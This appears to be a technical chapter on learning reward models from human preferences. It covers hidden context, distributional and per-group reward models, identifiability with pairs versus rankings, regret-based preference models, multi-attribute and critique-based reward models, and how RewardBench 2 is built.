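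Best-of-n selection between these two answers would always pick A. After reinforcement learning with λ = 1, a model that initially wrote each answer half the time would write A 55% of the time. The same model trained on mean utility instead would write B 98% of the time.

Mistakes in people's choices can help the fit rank the options correctly. If people follow the logistic rule with these utilities as their scores, the majority choose A only 73% of the time, because their preference is weak, while the minority almost never choose it. A's share of the labels falls to 40%, and B's fitted score is 0.40 higher than A's. This is the right order, but the gap is only a tenth of the gap in mean utility. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 paper, also criticises the standard fit for giving strong preferences too little influence and weak or uncertain ones too much.

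All of this assumes that one person's utility of 10 can be compared with another person's utility of 1. Error-free choices can't establish this, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten leaves those choices unchanged. Comparing mean utilities therefore requires assuming that a point of utility is worth the same to everyone. (Their zero points needn't match, since adding a constant to all of one person's utilities raises every answer's mean equally.) Someone who rejects that assumption might rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, in which case A would lead by 0.55 to 0.45. With noisy choices, the equivalent assumption is that everyone has the same rationality coefficient. Otherwise, someone who makes fewer errors can appear to have stronger preferences.

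### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is hidden context in most datasets. Lapses of attention are also hidden context, as are the instructions if the developer pools labels given under different ones.

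Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

Their main theorem extends the earlier result about average win rates to any hidden context. As before, every pair must be equally likely to come up, and the model must be free to give any answer any score. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, a small penalty on squared scores to keep the scores finite, and a fixed probability of each result for each pair, regardless of which answer comes first.

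A's average win rate is also the mean, over all people, of the share of other answers that each person likes less than A. The fit therefore replaces utility with a percentile rank. With only two answers, a strong preference counts no more than a weak one, because the preferred answer ranks first whether its utility is 10 or 1.

With more answers, ranks do pick up some of the intensity. For example, we can add eight mediocre answers to the worked case. The majority likes all eight less than A and B, while the minority places them below B but above A. A's average win rate is still 0.55, but B's is now 0.94. The added answers give the fit its only evidence that the minority's preference is strong, which is a reason not to dismiss average win rates for depending on the other answers offered.

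The Borda count also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the majority choose against B in every comparison, B's average win rate drops to 0.45 and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive and note that voting theorists have long known about the weakness.

The learned order matches the order of mean utility, under mild conditions, if the hidden context adds an independent disturbance to each answer's utility, with the same distribution for all answers. This assumption describes random error fairly well but taste poorly, because someone who dislikes one joke will probably dislike the next. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in the general case, no deterministic method can always recover the order of mean utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

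### Predicting a distribution of scores

Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the network returns a mean and a standard deviation, and the score follows a normal distribution:

P(A over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)).

The other version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, like the grade distributions described earlier, but it counts ties as half a win. Suppose A has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A beats B 60% of the time. But A's 1st percentile is −3.2 and B's is −0.2, so a cautious developer who ranks by that percentile would choose B.

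Careless labels and clashing values can both widen the spread, so the spread alone can't be used to tell them apart. The model also draws the scores for A and B independently, so it can't learn that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and the researchers hid which criterion applied to each comparison. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

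| Labels and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Orders helpfulness pairs correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, normal distribution, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, evenly spaced scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, evenly spaced scores, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

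Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, as both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the single score. Ranking by the 1st percentile produced the improvement, but it lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points compared with the single score.

The researchers also measured what share of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer. In the normal version, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. In the other version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, since the share was lowest on the mixture. But the normal version gave 0.53 on the mixture, while the other gave the same value on harmlessness labels, which followed a single set of instructions. A developer therefore needs a comparison dataset to interpret the number.

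This experiment mixed two sets of instructions, which isn't quite the same as mixing people with different values. Caution makes sense when low scores stand for harm, but its effect in the Pell Grant example is less clear. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the score for high-income students by 1 point and raises it for low-income students by 20. If leaving it out counts as 0 for everyone, the worst outcome is the −1 from mentioning it, so a cautious rule favors leaving it out. If mentioning it counts as 0 for everyone, the worst outcome is the −20 from leaving it out, so the same rule favors mentioning it, even though the preferences are identical. Ranking by the worst scores therefore requires comparing people's zero points as well as their units.

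### Giving each group its own scores

One option is a mixture model, as in the earlier discussion of near-copies. Fang and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry version as

P(A over B) = sum over groups of (group's share of people) × σ(group's score for A − group's score for B).

Fitting it is circular. Learning a group's scores requires knowing who belongs to it, and working out who belongs to it requires the scores. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, alternate between the two, using DPO to train one language model per group:

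1. Choose the number of groups, copy the starting model once for each, and give the groups equal shares. A rough clustering of the annotators supplies the first assignments.
2. For each annotator and each group, multiply the group's share by the probabilities that its model gives to all of that annotator's choices.
3. Divide by the total over groups. The result is the probability that the annotator belongs to each group.
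4. Set each group's new share to its average membership probability.
5. Retrain every group's model on all the labels, weighting each label by the annotator's probability of belonging to that group.
6. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups have equal shares and an annotator makes three choices. The first group's model gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second group's gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so the annotator belongs to the first group with probability 0.85. Based on the first choice alone, that probability would be 0.67. Each additional label from the same annotator makes the grouping clearer, provided that the developer recorded who gave it.

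The procedure can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor one. As Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge, people's tastes probably lie along a spectrum. The groups are a convenient approximation.

### Shared scores and personal weights

Low-rank reward modelling, which Bose and colleagues introduced in *LoRe* (2025), doesn't sort people into groups. Its network gives each answer several basic scores, and each person combines them with their own weights:

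personal score = weight 1 × basic score 1 + weight 2 × basic score 2 + …

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) describes training the basic scores and everyone's weights together to minimise the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a new person, the developer freezes the basic scores and fits only that person's weights, using logistic regression on a few of their choices.

Suppose A has basic scores of 2 and 0, and B has 0 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 1.6 and B at 0.4, and so chooses A 77% of the time. Someone with the weights reversed chooses it 23% of the time. The original method requires weights that are at least zero and sum to 1. Freedman drops that rule so that some people can dislike what others like. The rule also prevents one person's scores from all being ten times another's, which matters for the argument about intensity.

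The basic scores don't have to correspond to named qualities such as brevity or warmth. A developer can also include information about the user, such as a profile or some earlier choices, in the text the reward model reads. The same network then scores an answer differently for different people. This makes hidden context an input, but a profile can only help with the differences it describes.

### What anonymous pairs can't reveal

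Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to do so. They credit this to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, and its result is narrower.

A distribution of preferences is identifiable if no other distribution would produce the same data, no matter how much is collected. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights vary between people, and that each person gives one label. If half the population has certain weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, the labels for every pair of answers split 50 to 50. This happens whatever the weights are, so it is impossible to infer them from the labels.

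Asking people to choose among three answers can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, even when every pair splits evenly in both. Suppose half the people score A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. Asked for a favourite among the three, people choose A 44% of the time, B 12% and C 44%. If everyone were indifferent, each answer would get 33%. B's share is lower in the divided population because B is unlikely to be anyone's favourite.

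Fox and colleagues proved the general theorem in econometrics in 2012. One favourite out of three from each of infinitely many people is enough to recover the distribution of people's weights if each person's choices follow the exponential rule, the features vary freely around zero, people's weights don't affect which answers they see, and extreme weights are rare enough. The result depends heavily on the first condition, because a population of identical people whose tastes swing from day to day would produce the same 44, 12 and 44. Three-way choices can therefore show that opposing tastes exist, but not that they belong to different people.

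The severity of the problem with pairs depends on what the developer assumes about the population. If tastes can have any distribution, the problem affects every population, because adding equal numbers of people with opposite weights introduces preferences that pairwise comparisons can't reveal. If there are exactly two groups, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairs identify a Bradley-Terry mixture except for a vanishingly small set of score combinations. In a toy example in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), fitting a model with the correct number of annotators, two, recovered both people's preferences without information about who gave which label.

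Rankings of three answers aren't always enough to identify a mixture either. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) studies a model in which each group has its own score for every answer, with no features linking the scores. In this model, rankings of up to 2k − 1 answers can't identify every mixture of k groups. Two groups therefore need rankings of four answers, which are sufficient, and three groups need rankings of at least six.

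Knowing who gave each label helps more than having people compare longer lists. Chidambaram and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons identify one person's weights if that person's choice probabilities are known for enough different pairs, at least as many as there are features. When annotators are known and each labels many pairs, the survey is therefore wrong to call longer lists "necessary". But with thousands of features, nobody could label enough pairs, which is why describing each person with a handful of weights is attractive.

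A developer can measure how much people differ without collecting enough labels to describe any one person's preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of standard methods can't estimate the variance of people's score gaps from anonymous labels, but that two labels from each person, on different pairs, make this possible. If the people who prefer A to B also tend to prefer D to E, the developer learns that they share a taste.

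### How well do personal models predict choices?

*LoRe* reports that its method makes better predictions than earlier personalised methods, both for people in the training data and for new people, and stays effective as the number of users grows. Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that ten comparisons are enough to infer a new person's weights, according to Freedman.

Whether ten choices are enough to estimate a person's weights depends on which answers the person compares. Suppose a person has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on two basic scores. If one score favours A by 2 points in each comparison and the other favours B by 2, ten choices fix the first weight to within about 0.3 either way. If the scores favour A and B by only half a point, the margin is more than 1, so the choices give almost no information about a weight that has to lie between 0 and 1. A developer should therefore ask new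 users to compare answers on which existing users disagree sharply.

The 2025 revision of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper reports results for the group method on simulated people. In one test, the researchers generated annotators from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per person. They trained on 1,500 people and tested on another 400. Averaged over the four countries, the group models correctly predicted 73.5% of choices, and a single shared model 73.0%. Even separate models for each country, trained with the correct country labels, reached only 74.0%. The shared model did better than the group models in Indonesia and Mexico.

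The other test used three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and just one choice per person:

| Method | Two opposite personalities | Third personality |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 52.2% | 66.6% |
| Groups, choices between two | 53.3% | 65.1% |
| Groups, choices among three | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true personality known | 76.7% | 71.0% |

Choices among three helped where the theory predicts, although each also contains more information than a choice between two. For the opposite pair, the method still achieved only about a quarter of the gain that would have come from knowing the personalities. These figures are also generous, because the researchers assigned each personality the group model that best fitted its test data. A real system would have to use a new person's own choices to place them in a group.

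Results for real people also depend on how much of their disagreement would persist if they were asked again. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports a check of an AI judge that simulates users' clicks, for which its two authors labelled the same 204 comparisons. They agreed on 142 of them, or 69.6%. A prediction that ignores who is choosing can match only one of the two people on each of the other 62, so it can't match more than 85% of all the labels. A personal model could gain the remaining 15 points if the disagreements reflect differences in taste, but none of them if they are slips, and one label per person on each comparison isn't enough to tell which they are.

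The same check gives a reason for caution about simulated users. The judge picked the authors' answer in 119 of the 142 comparisons where the authors agreed with each other. But when it gave the answer it preferred a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, averaging 0.80, the authors chose that answer only 66% of the time.

### Someone still has to decide

Personal reward models don't remove the need for a collective decision. A developer may have to ship one model to everyone, or set a rule on dangerous requests that shouldn't vary with the user's taste. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes that a single model should maximise the average reward across types of user. That is defensible, but it again assumes that the types' rewards are measured in the same unit.

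We now add a compromise answer, C, to the worked case. The 55% give A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 0.8, and the 45% give them 0, 10 and 8.

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Majority in each pair | A |
| Average win rate | A |
| Highest mean utility | B |
| Smallest worst loss compared with a person's favourite | B |
| Highest mean after rescaling each person's utilities to 0–1 | C |

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It doesn't identify a single best rule for doing this, because its impossibility theorems show that no rule has every property one would want. But ordinary training already applies a rule, so there is no way to avoid using one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point about preference learning generally.

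Chidambaram and colleagues choose to limit the loss of the worst-off group. They repeatedly retrain one model, giving more weight to whichever group is losing most compared with its own model. In the poll data, the largest loss was 1.73 points, against 3.18 for ordinary DPO. In the personality data, the largest loss was 3.44 points, against 4.14. The points are on each group's own learned scale, so comparing groups again assumes that the scales match.

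Freedman prefers a vote. A language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman's main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to each juror's next choice. This rule works well with near-copies. In the earlier example, A and its copy each got 30% of the votes and B got 40%. Eliminating either copy gives the other 60%, so it wins. A developer can inspect how each juror voted and change the rule or the jury without retraining the reward models.

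But this vote uses only rankings, so in the worked case A wins however much the minority cares. Voting theory also assumes a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an almost unlimited range of answers. Freedman gets a fixed list by generating the candidates first. This gives considerable power to whoever writes the instructions for that step, because a jury can't elect a compromise that isn't on the list.

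## What the annotator is assumed to be judging

Each juror in Freedman's vote ranks answers by a score, as an ordinary reward model does. The models described so far differ in how they turn scores into choices or combine them across people, but not in what the score represents. When people judge behaviour over time, such as a clip of a robot, the modeller has to assume which summary of the clip determines their choice. When they judge text, the modeller has to assume which qualities make an answer good and how those qualities combine. If the assumption is wrong, the system can learn the wrong goal even if annotators never make a mistake.

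### Rewards collected or decisions made

Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by the sum of its rewards, and most later work on robots and games copied them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores where the clip begins and ends. They propose scoring it by regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Let the value of a situation be the total reward that perfect behaviour would collect from there on, on average. Then

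regret of a step = value of the situation − value of taking the chosen action and behaving perfectly afterwards.

A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, and the clip with less regret is more likely to win:

P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

Suppose a delivery van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for every move. It starts four moves away, so its starting position is worth 46 points. A coin worth 1 point lies one move in the opposite direction. In clip A, the van makes two moves towards the destination. In clip B, it makes two moves the other way and picks up the coin.

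| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | −2 | −1 |
| Value of the van's situation at the end | 48 | 44 |
| Total | 46 | 43 |
| Regret (46 minus the total) | 0 | 3 |

Annotators choose A 27% of the time if they judge by the sum of rewards and 95% of the time if they judge by regret.

The two models also treat luck differently. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high sum of rewards but also positive regret, because on average a ticket costs more than it pays out.

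### What the labels can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove a theorem that favours the regret model. If annotators judge by regret and label every possible pair of clips infinitely often, any reward function that fits those labels perfectly has the same optimal behaviour as the true one. The proof works because clips containing only optimal actions have zero regret, so they tie for the top of the ranking. Together, these clips show which actions are optimal in every situation.

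Labels based on the sum of rewards don't provide this guarantee. If we add 2 to the reward for every move, each move gives the van a reward of 1 instead of −1. Both clips in a pair have the same length, so both sums rise equally and the labels stay the same. But the best plan is now to keep driving forever without arriving.

Gambles cause a different failure. Suppose a safe action pays 0, and a risky one pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. An annotator who judges by reward and makes no errors will rank the prize first, the safe action second and the loss third in both cases, so the labels can't show which action is better. With logistic errors, the labels differ only slightly, because the annotator chooses the prize over the safe action 99.998% of the time when the prize is 11 and 99.988% when it is 9. An annotator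 who judges by regret would prefer the risky action when the prize is 11 and the safe one when it is 9, whether the gamble won or lost.

The theorem assumes that annotators can recognize optimal behaviour, which is doubtful in hard tasks. It also shows only which kind of label would be more informative, so an experiment is needed to find out which kind people give.

### Tests with people

Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid by explaining the rewards as amounts of money and letting them play. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for the sum of rewards and 0.69 for guessing. This means the model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of 57% with regret and 54% with the sum of rewards. Regret fits better, but most of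 the variation in people's choices remains unexplained.

Regret was more useful for learning. With about 180 or more preferences, both models led to almost perfect driving. With between 18 and 91, regret led to it more often. The setup also favored the sum of rewards, because the researchers had collected extra clips only to help that model. Without those clips, it led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

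This game involved no chance, so a clip with low regret always left the van better off overall. The experiment therefore shows that people consider more than the rewards in the clip, but it can't show whether they judge the decisions or the likely result.

Several of the same researchers later tested whether people can be influenced to follow a particular preference model, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned people to different versions of the game, with 9 to 43 people in each. Displaying each clip's regret or its sum of rewards moved choices towards the displayed quantity, and so did teaching people to calculate either one. When people learned the calculation in one game and then judged another, only the training on rewards still had a significant effect. Even so, untrained people matched regret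 more closely than people trained on rewards matched the sum of rewards.

The wording of the question also affected people's choices. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards those predicted by the sum of rewards. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them towards those predicted by regret, but not significantly. In a version with random teleportation, where a good decision can have a bad result and vice versa, a question meant to focus people on results moved them that way, but not significantly. It also unintentionally moved them significantly towards judging decisions.

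These groups were small, and the experiments aren't an independent check on the 2022 study, but they show that what people judge depends partly on what the interface asks. A developer could therefore change the question so that people's answers fit the model better, instead of changing the model. But when people were trained to judge by rewards, their labels fit the reward-based model better and the van still learned poorly from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what such labels can reveal.

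*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two. It accounts for what is likely to follow a clip but, according to the paper, assumes less knowledge of how the environment works than the regret model does.

### Regret for a single answer

For one answer to one prompt, the distinction nearly disappears. The best available answer is the same for A and B, so its value cancels when we subtract one regret from the other:

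regret(B) − regret(A) = (best − r(B)) − (best − r(A)) = r(A) − r(B).

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for using regret to model preferences over text, because annotators compare an answer with better ones they can imagine. If they imagine the same ideal for both answers, it cancels out and leaves the ordinary score gap. The paper's method, RePO, is meant to capture more than this gap by also accounting for deviations that depend on the model's behaviour.

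Regret matters more in long conversations. A clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately, but it may be the best move if the next answer depends on the user's reply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice of preference model to matter in such conversations, but they tested only grid games.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

With text, the harder problem is deciding what the score should include. An annotator may care about correctness, helpfulness, safety and length, and one label combines them all. Multi-attribute reward models separate them by training on a rating for each attribute. Annotators rate each answer, usually on a scale such as 1 to 5, and the network learns to predict all the ratings by minimizing squared error.

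A well-known example from 2024 is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They built it in four steps:

1. Take a Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and replace its one output with 19, fitted to ratings from eight datasets.
2. Subtract some of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, just enough that they no longer correlate with verbosity on a reference dataset.
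3. Add a gate, a small network that reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1.
4. Train the gate on ordinary choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the weighted sum as the answer's score.

The gate can weight qualities differently for different prompts. Suppose A scores 4 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while B scores 2 and 5. For a prompt about dangerous chemicals, with weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, A wins by 3.6 to 2.6. For a prompt requesting help with algebra, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, B wins by 4.7 to 2.2.

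ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built from. The gain came mainly from reasoning and difficult chat questions. But ArmoRM also learned from many extra ratings and choices, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate scores contributed.

The second step was necessary because most of the attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. It was only partly successful, because removing the average correlation with length doesn't stop length from affecting a model's scores on particular questions. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports ArmoRM's results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. ArmoRM's accuracy was 82.5% when the right answer was detailed and the wrong one was brief, but only 50.1% when the styles were reversed. For Skywork,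 a single-score model of the same size, accuracy was 89.0% and 46.6%.

### Weights that depend on the pair

A weighted sum is a single number, however many attributes it uses, so preferences based on it cannot form a cycle if the weights are fixed. This also applies to ArmoRM, whose gate computes the weights from the prompt alone and so gives every answer to that prompt the same weights.

This changes if the weights can depend on which answers the annotator is comparing:

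P(A over B) = σ(sum over attributes of weight(A, B) × [attribute of A − attribute of B]).

In the earlier example, A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy, 2, 1 and 3 for clarity, and 1, 3 and 2 for tone. Suppose the annotator looks only at accuracy when comparing A with B, only at tone when comparing B with C, and only at clarity when comparing C with A. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each margin is one point, so each winner is preferred 73% of the time. Tversky's gamblers switched features in much the same way.

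Such a model is still more restricted than one that reads both answers and may return any probability. As long as no weight is negative, an answer better on every attribute always has the advantage. But the developer loses the single score, with the consequences for training described earlier. The weights are also hard to learn from choices. In this example A beats B on both accuracy and clarity, so the developer can't tell from the label which attribute the annotator cared about.

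### Choices and ratings in one network

Careful ratings are expensive. HelpSteer2 has only about 20,000 rated answers, while datasets of simple choices can be much larger. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore train one network on both. It has one output for overall preference and several for attributes, and its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on choices plus the squared error on ratings. The ratings are meant to help the network distinguish several kinds of quality, and the choices to help it predict which answers are better overall.

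They prove that if ratings and choices are positively related, an answer's average attribute score is at least

c × (preference score) − ε,

where c and ε are constants. This is weaker than it looks. With c = 0.5 and ε = 2, an answer with a preference score of 4 has an average attribute score of at least 0, and one with a preference score of 2 has at least −1. The second could still have the higher attribute score.

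In the main experiments, the joint model did much better than either kind of training alone. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, for example, it averaged 77.8% on RewardBench, compared with 68.5% for Bradley-Terry. But the joint model was trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings as well as the choices.

A smaller experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model controls for this better. The researchers turned UltraFeedback's ratings into choices and trained one model on the choices alone and another on the choices and ratings together. These are the results on RewardBench, using the preference output of the joint model:

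| Category | Choices only | Choices and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Difficult chat | 40.7% | 43.4% |
| Safety | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Reasoning | 36.7% | 49.6% |
| Average | 52.9% | 56.4% |

Guessing would get about 50% in each category, so most of the improvement is reasoning accuracy rising from below chance to about chance. Even here the joint model had an advantage, because ratings contain more information than the choices derived from them.

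The reverse comparison is fairer. A model trained only on HelpSteer2's ratings averaged 51.3%, and adding choices derived from those same ratings, which contained no new information, raised this to 56.8%. The gain again came mostly from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 73.3%, while accuracy on chat fell by five points. Combining the two losses seems to help, but these models are too weak for the result to be much evidence about stronger ones.

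Zhang, Liu and colleagues also trained a language model to optimize the scores. Training against the Bradley-Terry model made its answers more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. Training against the joint model improved all five qualities. However, they measured these qualities with the joint model's own attribute outputs. They also used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and omitting it makes such failures more likely than in ordinary training.

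### Learning from written reasons

Annotators who rate an answer judge it on an attribute that the developer chose in advance, but those who write a reason can mention anything, including a particular mistake. This difference matters most for reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers, because a model with a bad critique still has an even chance of choosing correctly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model and the human critic both prefer A, but the model praises its structure and calls both answers accurate, while the human objects to B's historical errors. If training used only the preference label, the model would still receive full reward.

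Their method uses human critiques to reward the reasons as well:

1. The model reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique and chooses one.
2. If it disagrees with the human choice, it gets a reward of 0, whatever its critique.
3. If it agrees, it gets a reward of 1. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, then extracts the main points from the model's critique and the human's, and measures their overlap.
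4. If the overlap is above 0.5, the model gets a bonus.
5. Reinforcement learning makes critiques more likely if they earn more than the model's other attempts at the same pair.

The overlap measure, F1, combines the share of the model's points that match the human's with the share of the human's points that the model also made. Suppose the human made two points and the model made three. If one matches, F1 is 0.4 and the model gets no bonus, but if two match, F1 is 0.8 and the model gets the bonus.

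Few datasets include human critiques, so Wang, Wang and colleagues use the pairs that have them to train another model to predict the reward. This model is mostly used to fill in the bonus for pairs without human critiques. They keep updating it during training because the critiques it scores keep changing.

The human reasons helped the judging model tell sound critiques from flawed ones. On 49 critiques that the researchers had marked as sound or flawed, GPT-5 mini judged 49% correctly by itself and 86% when it could compare them with a human critique. The sample is small, and similarity to a human critique is an imperfect test of soundness, since two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons.

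For a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding the critiques raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven listed scores average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when the researchers used the trained models to improve another language model. In comparisons by four AI judges, the language model trained with critique rewards won 52% of the time and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. Using the reward model trained on critiques to select the best of eight programs raised accuracy from 77% to 86%, while using the one trained only on choices lowered it to 75%.

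### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

All of this treats people's ratings and reasons as an account of why they chose as they did, and that account can be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none mentioned position when asked why. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and handed them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it.

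Those were quick choices between similar options, and an annotator who has found a false date in an answer probably knows more about why they preferred one answer. But a general reason such as "clearer" or "more thorough" could easily follow from a first impression. Wang, Wang and colleagues show that matching human reasons improves a model's choices. We would expect this if the reasons point to real differences between the answers, even if some other difference caused the choice.

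Ratings raise the same doubt. If an annotator likes an answer and therefore rates it highly on everything, the ratings will predict the choice without explaining it. Suppose answer A gets 4 for accuracy, clarity and tone, and answer B gets 3 for each. Any set of weights that sums to 1 gives the same gap of 1 point, so these ratings can't determine the weights. The weights start to matter when a trained model writes answers that are clearer but less accurate. The strong correlation between ArmoRM's attributes and verbosity suggests that this problem is real, though longer answers may also be better in several ways at once.

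A direct test would change one feature of a response at a time. If 80% of annotators prefer A and most of them cite a wrong date in B, a researcher could correct the date and show the pair to new annotators. The date explains little of the preference if A still wins 78% of the time, and nearly all of it if A's share falls to 50%. The new annotators should choose without being asked about accuracy, because the experiments with reworded questions suggest that asking could itself change what they judge.

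A stated reason can be worth learning from even if it didn't cause the choice. An annotator may pick an answer for its confident tone and then justify the choice by pointing out a real error in the other answer. A model that learns to detect such errors will predict that annotator's choices less well than one that learns to favour a confident tone, but it will be better at finding correct answers.

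## Whether richer models judge quality better

A preference model can get better at predicting people's choices while getting worse at finding correct answers, so whether it has improved depends on the test. Researchers use four kinds:

- Held-out choices: the model predicts labels it hasn't seen, usually from the same annotators.
- Benchmark accuracy: the model chooses between answers that the designers have marked right or wrong.
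- Best-of-n selection: the model picks from what a language model actually writes, and an outside measure grades the picks.
- Training: a language model learns from the scores, and an outside measure grades the result.

The first two can differ widely. In the earlier example of length bias, annotators chose the long wrong answer in 160 of 200 pairs and judged the other 800 correctly. A reward model that always picks the right answer matches 84% of these labels. One that has learned to pick the long answer in those 200 pairs and the right answer in the rest matches 96% of the labels but only 80% of the answer key.

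Selection and training are harder tests because they search for high-scoring answers, and so tend to find the ones the model overrates.

### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 questions, most of them real, previously unpublished messages to chatbots. Outside the ties subset, each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model gets the point if it scores the right answer highest, so random guessing would get 25%.

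| Subset | Questions | The right answer | The wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Is accurate | Contain factual errors, some made on request |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as using no letter u | Break the rule |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a risky request | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Addresses the question | Address a slightly different question |
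| Ties | 102 | Is one of several valid answers | Are invalid |

The labels are more reliable in some subsets than in others. The researchers checked every math and safety question by hand, and used programs to check compliance with the precise instructions. For factuality, they used two language models and discarded the roughly 30% of questions on which the models disagreed. For focus, they checked the method of producing wrong answers but not every question.

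The ties subset has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 5, green 4.5, blue 4 and the wrong answer, pink, 1. The gap of 3 exceeds the spread of 1, so the model passes both parts. If it gave them 9, 6, 4 and 3, every right answer would still outscore pink, but the gap would be only 1 and the spread 5. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards always writing "red".

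The final score is the plain average of the six subset scores, so a ties question counts almost five times as much as a focus question.

### From benchmark score to use

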